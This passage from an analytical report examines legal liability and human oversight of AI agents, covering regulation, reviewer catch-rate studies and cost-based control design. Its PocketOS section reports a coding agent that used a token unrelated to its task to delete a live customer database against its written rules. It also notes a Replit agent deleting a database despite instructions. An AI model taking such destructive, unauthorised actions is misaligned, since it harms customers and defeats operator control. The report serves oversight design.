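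These duties already bind firms that the FCA regulates. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that the business and its senior managers remain responsible when an agent acts. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can penalise a manager whose area breaks the rules if the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. This test is very close to the one for negligence, and it applies to a named individual. A manager who approved an agent's deployment would want a record of the questions they asked about its supervision and the answers they received.

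The guidance is less precise about what supervision should involve. O'Hanlon (2026) writes in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, goes somewhat further. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it recommends that consumers be able to give an agent authority that is "bounded, revocable, verifiable". Another firm, TLT, reports that human control should remain meaningful where decisions affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers. Deloitte takes the review to mean that approving a system at launch and reviewing it periodically will no longer be enough.

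UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, opposed new rules or guidance before regulators understand the technology well enough. It wanted regulators' expectations of agents to be proportionate, based on risk and limited to points of real uncertainty. The FCA has since published examples but no new rules, which is close to what UK Finance requested. A firm whose agent does not resemble any of the examples still has to rely on its own judgement.

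### Texas, Colorado and the White House accord

Texas and Colorado both passed laws that rewarded firms for following a recognised framework, but only the Texas law still does. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly prohibits deliberate abuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and does not require businesses to supervise their AI agents.

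The Texas defence is narrow. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence also covers violations the company discovers through testing or feedback from others. A company that adopts a framework but never looks for problems gets no protection from this defence. The defence also doesn't help against an injured client's negligence claim, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

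Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been far more useful to a court. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and presumed that firms complying with the Act had met it. Firms that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and found and corrected their own violations, would also have had a defence. None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care to which the presumption applied.

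Colorado's SB 26-189 covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that people can have a human reconsider an adverse decision in some cases, but many industries are exempt. The attorney general must make detailed rules before the law takes effect. Individuals cannot sue under it, but the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

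A right to reconsideration is a form of later review that depends on the affected person noticing the error and complaining. That might work for someone refused a loan, but it would not help the bookkeeping firm's clients, who did not know their money was going to a fraudster.

At the federal level there are only voluntary commitments. Six developers and technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which does not cover the businesses that deploy these companies' agents. The accord could still affect liability, because an auditor's report may later show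 what a developer knew about an agent's faults, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

### Checkpoints instead of constant approval

The Singapore Consensus is the clearest statement that agents should not need human approval for every action. It came out of a conference in May 2026 and has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It consists of two non-binding reports. The main report sets priorities for safety research, and the companion report lists ten principles for managing agents.

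The companion report argues that as agents take on longer chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". Bengio and colleagues instead recommend human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent live, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Developers should build agents that can pause and request a decision, and deployers should choose where they must do so. If one agent delegates work to others, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

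Some products already work this way. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. Amazon's tools for building agents let a person either approve a proposed action or take over and change its details. The ability to make changes matters because a reviewer who can only approve or reject may let a slightly wrong payment through to avoid restarting the task.

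Bengio and colleagues would have developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when people can relax approval requirements. This is sensible in principle, but an update to the underlying model can suddenly change how the agent behaves. A deployer that relaxes its checks should keep the data that justified the decision and tighten the checks again after a major update.

The Consensus also requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. This is more demanding than the last item in Article 14's list, which a stop button alone would satisfy even though it would not have brought back Yue's emails.

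Singapore's framework for agents, which is also voluntary, agrees most closely with the Consensus. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. In a case study of OpenClaw, it adds that the kill switch should run separately from the agent. IMDA staff helped write the Consensus and ran its secretariat, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The Financial Stability Board's advice to set risk-based triggers carries more weight as a second opinion.

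Article 14 is compatible with checkpoints because it requires oversight to match the risk and, except for biometric matches, does not generally require approval before each action. The Mills Review also ties human control to the possible harm, but puts less emphasis on reversibility. NIST's framework leaves the timing to each organisation. The safety framework from China's standards committee TC260 concentrates on stopping the system, and calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. None of these texts recommends that a person approve every action of an ordinary business agent, so a claimant who argues for that standard of care will find little support in them.

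### The texts compared

| Text | Who oversees | When | Competence | Power to stop | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use; before acting on a remote biometric match | Necessary competence and training | Override, reverse or halt safely | System logs for at least six months |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | People in roles the organisation defines | The organisation decides | Training for those roles | A responsible person can deactivate the system | Written oversight procedures |
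| UK financial rules | The firm, with accountable senior managers | The firm decides | Senior managers must be fit for the role | No specific rule for agents | General business records |
| Singapore's agent framework | Human approvers | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and limits set by users | Training in how agents commonly fail | A kill switch separate from the agent | Logs of the agent's activity |
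| Singapore Consensus | People, with help from AI systems | Points set by risk, reversibility and sensitivity | No set level | Pause, redirect, stop and reverse | Enough to reconstruct what the agent did |

The texts are most consistent on the overseer's power to stop the system, so a deployer that cannot halt its agent quickly would struggle to find reputable guidance to support its position. The texts are much weaker on competence. The AI Act will make competent oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, but "necessary competence" could mean a morning's training or a professional qualification, depending on the task.

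Most of the record-keeping provisions cover the agent's actions rather than the overseer's. System logs might show that the clerk released a payment at 10:42 but not whether the clerk opened the invoice first, which would matter more in a negligence claim. The approval systems that Bengio and colleagues describe come closer to documenting oversight, because the agent resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records, but that record still does not prove that the overseer read anything before deciding.

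The bookkeeping firm falls short of the two Singapore texts, though neither binds it. With its £5,000 cap, the firm treated the size of a payment as the only sign of risk. But a payment to a new account is hard to reverse whatever its size, and it is unusual for a regular supplier to change banks suddenly, so under IMDA's list the agent should have stopped for approval before sending the first £900. The clients' lawyer could use the list to show that this precaution was known and practical.

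## How often human reviewers catch an AI system's errors

If the bookkeeping firm's agent had stopped for approval before paying the new account, a clerk would still have had to notice that something was wrong. In three experiments published in 2026, people caught between 14% and 60% of an AI agent's hidden mistakes or unwanted actions, depending on who they were and what they were checking.

The catch rate determines how much a reviewer's check matters in a negligence claim. If an agent makes a harmful error with probability e, and a reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the review lowers the probability of a loss by e × c, the P₀ − P₁ term in the Hand formula. A reviewer who catches 14% of errors lowers the risk by only about a seventh. A catch rate below half also makes causation hard to prove.

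### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known demonstration of automation bias, in which a robot guided 26 people before a simulated emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot during the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. People who hear a fire alarm have little time to think, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a bookkeeper reviews an AI tool's work.

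Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 as an example of how people come to pay less attention when a system is mostly reliable. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often, and the radiologists had no reason to expect so many errors.

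### Recent studies of doctors and recruiters

Newer medical studies mostly find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement because the AI was wrong, and in 29 they corrected a mistake with its help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not, though the AI may have failed on the harder cases.

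The most reassuring result comes from a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost a correct answer by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those. AI assistance also multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5.

Some people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this both among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and among the general public. The rate of following bad advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. A reviewer who overrules a correct agent also causes losses, for example by delaying payment to a genuine supplier.

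The choice of participants matters in studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their own jobs, so a firm could reasonably argue that laboratory figures understate how careful its accountants are.

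That argument is less convincing for errors that no single case reveals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They often overruled the AI, but this did not filter out the discrimination. A recruiter who looks at one rejected applicant cannot see that the agent rejects women more often than men, because somebody has to compare the results for hundreds of applicants to find that pattern.

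### People checking agents

An agent's work is harder to check than a diagnosis because the reviewer may not know where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

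Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a deployer should not offer its staff's familiarity with agents as evidence of good supervision. The fix rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an expert witness who cites an average catch rate should have to explain why it applies to the error in dispute.

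Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were actions nobody had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. That figure probably understates how carefully they reviewed the actions, because some unrequested actions were welcome, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed.

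Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest catch rate. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request partway through each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also used the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. Even so, this is by far the largest of the three experiments, and an opposing lawyer will quote it.

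### What approval rates say about care

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. These figures are the usual evidence for approval fatigue.

The experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence of whether reviewers are careless than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer was known. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine.

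Experienced users rely less on prior approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, users go from interrupting the agent in about 5% of its work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

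### Designs that raise the catch rate

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer makes automation bias measurable but does not eliminate it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still abandoned 38 correct judgements after seeing the AI's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. For a payment, the clerk could look up the supplier's bank details before seeing the agent's version.

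Reducing the number of approval requests did not help in Yan's experiment. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut their requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (40%). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After adjustment, their block rate differed by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) from that of people asked to approve every action.

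What an agent asks people to approve may matter more than how often it asks. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more changes than commands do, but a person can also judge a plan without understanding every technical step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A firm that lets a clerk approve a payment with one click but requires a form to reject it has made it easier to approve a mistaken payment than to stop it.

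**Seeded errors.** A firm can insert known errors into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Suppose the bookkeeping firm adds one false invoice to every hundred approvals and automatically blocks its payment. A clerk who handles four hundred approvals a day would see 80 false invoices in 20 working days, enough to estimate the clerk's catch rate to within about 11 percentage points.

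Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert, though only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small. Participants' success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had performed, though practice may explain part of the gain.

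**Limits on volume.** Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may arise because only testers who click quickly reach 50. None of these experiments tested a daily limit, but a clerk with 400 approvals a day passes 50 in about the first hour. Slowing the clerk down may not be enough, because in *Stuck on Suggestions* time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but no more frequent.

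**Review by another AI system.** Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding human review after the check would have raised the total to 943. Given these figures, a court applying the Hand formula would find it hard to fault a firm for leaving out the human reviewer.

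But the check was built to recognise obviously dangerous commands like these. A false invoice with new bank details looks like any other invoice, so an automated reviewer that sees only the invoice can miss it too. In separate tests, the improved check still missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even when an automated check works well, people can approve the actions it flags. In a third group in Yan's study, an AI system referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who let 46% of them through.

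Anthropic's automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A deployer that has told its insurer that staff approve every action should confirm that they still do.

### How mock jurors judge reviewers who used AI

Better reviewing does not guarantee a better result in court. When researchers tested how potential jurors judge radiologists who use AI, the order in which the radiologist worked made a large difference to their judgments.

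*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 people a written case about a patient with a suspected stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, still a majority. The diagnosis was the same in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for the process.

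Disagreeing with the AI is legally risky for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants in an earlier study judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality that AI had found than for missing one without AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that participants were more lenient if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, or if the participants learned the AI's error rate. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that doctors will stop disagreeing because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". The law would then encourage automation bias in the doctors who are supposed to check the AI.

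*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a more limited effect. The study described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor consulted an AI system about the chemotherapy dose. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, 1,202 American adults rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose at 5.45 on average, and one who rejected it at 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to the ratings. Ratings by 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults showed the same pattern. The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

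In all these studies, people read a short written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. Nobody has shown that the results apply to bookkeepers. Still, a firm whose clerk overrules an agent's fraud warning would be wise to have the clerk record the reason, because if the client sues, its lawyer will bring up the warning first.

### Whether to require human oversight at all

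Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in a 2022 article that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He argued that people generally cannot do what the rules ask, so the requirement makes a flawed system look safe and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when the system fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. Walter (2023), writing about the draft EU AI Act, also wanted human oversight to be tested, and wrote that oversight that failed the tests "should not be relied upon".

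The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. Catching errors is only one role. Htin draws on two others. In a friction role, the person deliberately slows the process down, and in a resilience role, the person takes over when the system cannot handle a case. A person may also be there to hear an affected customer's objections or to take responsibility for the decision. Each role needs its own design. Someone in a resilience role has to practise taking over, and someone who hears objections needs time to listen and power to change the result, but neither needs to look at every action.

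The evidence supports Green's narrower point that having a person review an agent's output does not by itself catch enough errors to make a bad agent safe. A person may still be useful in another role. The bookkeeping firm's clerk might be poor at spotting false invoices and still be the right person to telephone a supplier whose bank details have changed, since that job does not depend on noticing anything unusual. A deployer or insurer can ask what each reviewer is supposed to achieve, and give credit for error-catching only where somebody has measured it.

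### Signs of nominal oversight

Reviewers' own accounts are weak evidence of how often they catch errors, and their behaviour is more informative. Most participants who missed a silent defect were confident, and Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, including the one that blocked the least.

No minimum review time suits every decision, but the 1.2 seconds per decision that Cigna's reviewers allegedly spent would be too short for almost any judgement. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action and blocked most of the unrequested ones, because a sentence on the screen contained everything they needed. Participants who fixed a silent defect in code took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for those who missed it, although some of the extra time went on the repair. A firm can find its own minimum for approving invoices, for example, by timing a careful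 colleague who opens the invoice, the order and the supplier's record. If the typical approval takes a fifth of that time, the reviewer is not opening them.

A near-zero override rate is a warning sign only if the agent makes errors for people to catch. Suppose a later review of the firm's payments finds that one in 500 is wrong. A clerk who checks 400 a day should then see about 16 bad payments in a month of 20 working days, so a month without a single rejection would be hard to explain. Frequent overrides don't prove that the human review is good either, because the recruiters and bankers overruled fair and discriminatory advice alike.

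A reviewer may be able to reject individual payments but have no authority or means to stop the agent that keeps producing them. An assessor can ask who last paused the agent, how long it took and whether they needed a manager's permission. If nobody has ever paused it, the firm should have someone try during working hours. The firm should also check whether stopping the agent for a false alarm would cause a reviewer to miss a productivity target.

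## Deciding how much oversight each kind of action needs

Careful review costs money, and reviewers who have too much to check stop checking properly. A deployer therefore has to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's attention at all. It can do so in eight steps, most of which draw on IMDA's framework:

1. List everything the agent can do, and every system, file and credential it can reach.
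2. Rate each action by the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it happens and how many people it affects.
3. Remove access that the task does not need.
4. Cap the value and rate of what remains.
5. Choose prior approval, live monitoring or later review for each remaining action.
6. Name an overseer.
7. Test the stop control.
8. Reassess when the model, tools or permissions change.

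The order of the steps matters because a limit costs little once someone has set it, while a reviewer costs money on every action. A deployer that starts at step 5 will pay people to watch for actions the agent never needed to be able to take.

### Listing and rating the actions

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. Its instructions mention only refunds, but it logs in with a staff account, so it can also read order histories, email customers, export the customer database and send money to a card the customer did not use for the purchase. The list of actions used to decide how much oversight the agent needs should include all of these.

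To measure what such an agent could do, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests recording the highest value and speed of its transactions, the sensitive records it can open and the outsiders it can contact. It also suggests recording how long people need to detect, contain and reverse an error. The agent's speed and people's reaction time determine how much it can lose before anyone stops it. If a faulty refund agent can issue 20 refunds a minute at $40 each, and staff take ten minutes to notice and stop it, the retailer can lose $8,000. Some agents act far too fast for live monitoring. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

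IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that automates office software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides whether to use it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

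Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. Staff can reset a password again, but if the first reset let an impostor in, nobody can take back what the impostor read. A deployer should rate an action by its consequences, which may last long after someone has reversed it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The agent encountered a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

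The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The backups became unavailable too, so PocketOS used a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

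Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored all the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

**Instructions** might have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS could not have relied on them. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a storage volume at a hosting company. A rule against deleting any stored data would have been better, but agents can break even clear rules. Nolan (2025) reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

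**Access limits** would have prevented the deletion, either by restricting the token to domains or by keeping the agent from opening the file that contained it. Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have let the agent delete the live database, so PocketOS's safest option was to keep the token away from the agent.

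**Human approval** would have given someone a chance to prevent the deletion. But the command contained only the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, and did not show that the volume was in live use. An approver who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have agreed. Crane proposes requiring the approver to type the volume's name through a channel the agent cannot use. This is a better design because the approver has to find out what they are about to delete.

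A delay would have worked as well. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but the older route, which the agent used, deleted it immediately. Because the route apparently determined whether a deletion could be reversed, a deployer has to rate each route separately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

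Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". If a rental firm sued PocketOS for negligence, it would probably argue that a company should know what its credentials permit before it lets an agent work where it can reach them. PocketOS could answer that Railway gave no warning. That answer will be weaker for the next company, because Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days.

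### Removing access and setting caps

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations never to give an agent broad access and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A claimant could quote the second instruction against almost any business whose agent handles money. But the guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

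The guidance also warns against checking permissions only once. In its example, nobody has reviewed a purchasing agent's access since the agent was launched. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work. To prevent this, a system should check an agent's permissions every time the agent acts.

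The retailer can immediately remove the refund agent's ability to export the customer database, which it does not need, and its ability to send refunds anywhere other than the original card, since staff can handle the few customers whose card has expired. The payment system can also refuse any refund larger than the price of the order. For the remaining refunds, the retailer needs to cap each payment and the total per customer, per day and per minute. A cap of two refunds a minute would reduce the possible loss in ten minutes from $8,000 to $800. A rate cap can therefore make live monitoring practical where an agent would otherwise be too fast for it.

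A spending cap works best when it is close to the amount the deployer expects to pay. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, limits its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director authorises one payroll run, capped at base salaries plus a margin. The cap prevents a large overpayment, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending the correct total to the wrong accounts.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

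Suppose the refund agent makes an error on 1% of refunds, and each error loses the full refund. Human review costs $1.50 per refund and catches 70% of errors. For a $40 refund, review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.70 × $40, or $0.28.

| Average refund | Share of errors caught | Loss avoided per refund | Cost of review | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 70% | $0.28 | $1.50 | No |
| $600 | 70% | $4.20 | $1.50 | Yes |
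| $600 | 20% | $1.20 | $1.50 | No |

With careful reviewers, the break-even point is a refund of about $214, so the retailer could reasonably require prior approval for refunds above $200. In the last row, the reviewers are rushed, and each review still costs $1.50 but saves less than that. The retailer should still keep the review, and could give reviewers twice as long. If that raised the cost to $3.00 per review and restored the 70% catch rate, review would again save more than it costs.

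The alternative is a hard limit, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order, which works even when staff are tired. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company uses this approach in its example of a refund agent. It starts with approved tools and transaction limits, has independent testers attempt unauthorised actions, and treats human approval as an optional addition.

For the $40 refunds, reviewing one in fifty afterward costs an average of three cents per refund. This recovers very little money directly, but it can show that the agent has started making more errors. In a batch of 10,000, reviewers would check 200 and normally find one or two errors. If the agent's error rate jumped to 10%, they would find about 14.

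The calculation includes overpayments, which are the retailer's own loss. In a customer's negligence claim, a court applying the Hand formula would consider losses to other people, for example when the agent sends a refund to the wrong person. A retailer that counted only its own losses could therefore skip a review that a court would expect.

### Adding a rare loss that nobody can reverse

Now suppose the retailer never removed the agent's ability to export the customer database. The agent might attach the whole database to an email confirming a refund. Nobody could recall the email, and the loss would be $2 million. The retailer thinks the probability is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per refund, and assumes reviewers would catch 70% of these errors too.

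At the lower probability, reviewing a $40 refund avoids another $0.14 in expected losses, or $0.42 in total, which is still far below the $1.50 cost of the review. At the higher probability, it avoids another $14, so review is clearly justified. Review becomes worthwhile above a probability of about 1 in 1.15 million.

The retailer won't soon be able to tell from experience whether the probability of a leak is above the break-even point. If it handles 300,000 refunds a year and the true probability is the higher figure, 1 in 100,000, it still has a 5% chance of a year without a leak. One leak-free year would therefore be only just enough evidence against that figure. To rule out everything above the break-even point with the same confidence, the retailer would need about 3.4 million refunds without a leak. That would take more than 11 years, and the model would have changed many times by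 then.

The retailer also cannot just use the probability it considers most likely. If it gives the higher probability an 8% chance of being right and the lower one 92%, reviewing each $40 refund is already worth $1.50. Averages also understate the problem for a small company that could not survive a $2 million loss.

But reviewing every refund would cost $450,000 a year and still miss three leaks in ten. Suppose an engineer could block the export for $5,000. Even at the lowest probability in the range, the expected loss from leaks is $60,000 a year, so the retailer can justify the block without knowing the true probability. If the agent needed to export, the retailer would have to require approval for each export or, as Dayos does with security changes, have people do the exports.

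The retailer's decisions might then look like this:

| Action | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only the order in question | Later review of a sample |
| Refund up to $200 | Original card, order price, totals per customer and per day | Later review of one in fifty |
| Refund above $200 | The same | Prior approval |
| Run of refunds at unusual speed | Two a minute | Live monitoring, with an alarm |
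| Email a customer | Fixed wording, no attachments | Later review of a sample |
| Export customer data, or pay a different card | Access removed | Staff do it themselves |

### The overseer and the stop control

One named person should be responsible for these arrangements. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore assigns a "use case owner" to an agent that drafts reports. The owner makes sure the agent has suitable oversight, while other people build the system and review its drafts. The overseer also needs a deputy. IMDA advises that a system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, so a $600 refund would wait until the overseer or deputy returned.

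To test the stop control, the retailer can start a run of dummy refunds, have the overseer stop it, and measure the time from the stop to the last refund sent. Halting the agent may not cancel refunds already queued at the payment provider. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also wants staff to be able to restrict an agent or revoke its access. Revoking access helps if the agent does not respond, provided the payment system checks the agent's credentials for each payment.

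The retailer should update the earlier calculation with the test result. If staff need 25 minutes instead of ten to notice and stop a fault, the possible loss at two refunds a minute rises from $800 to $2,000. The retailer can then accept that possible loss, lower the rate cap or improve the alarm.

### Reassessment after changes

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company lists triggers for reassessment, including a new model version, different prompts or data sources, new tools, wider permissions, higher approval thresholds, more customers and a near miss. It prefers a targeted reassessment if the deployer can show which controls the change left unaffected. IMDA would let minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, go through a lighter review. Some lighter review is necessary because few firms could repeat the whole procedure after every prompt edit. But a small change in wording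 can alter what an agent does, so the firm should at least repeat its tests.

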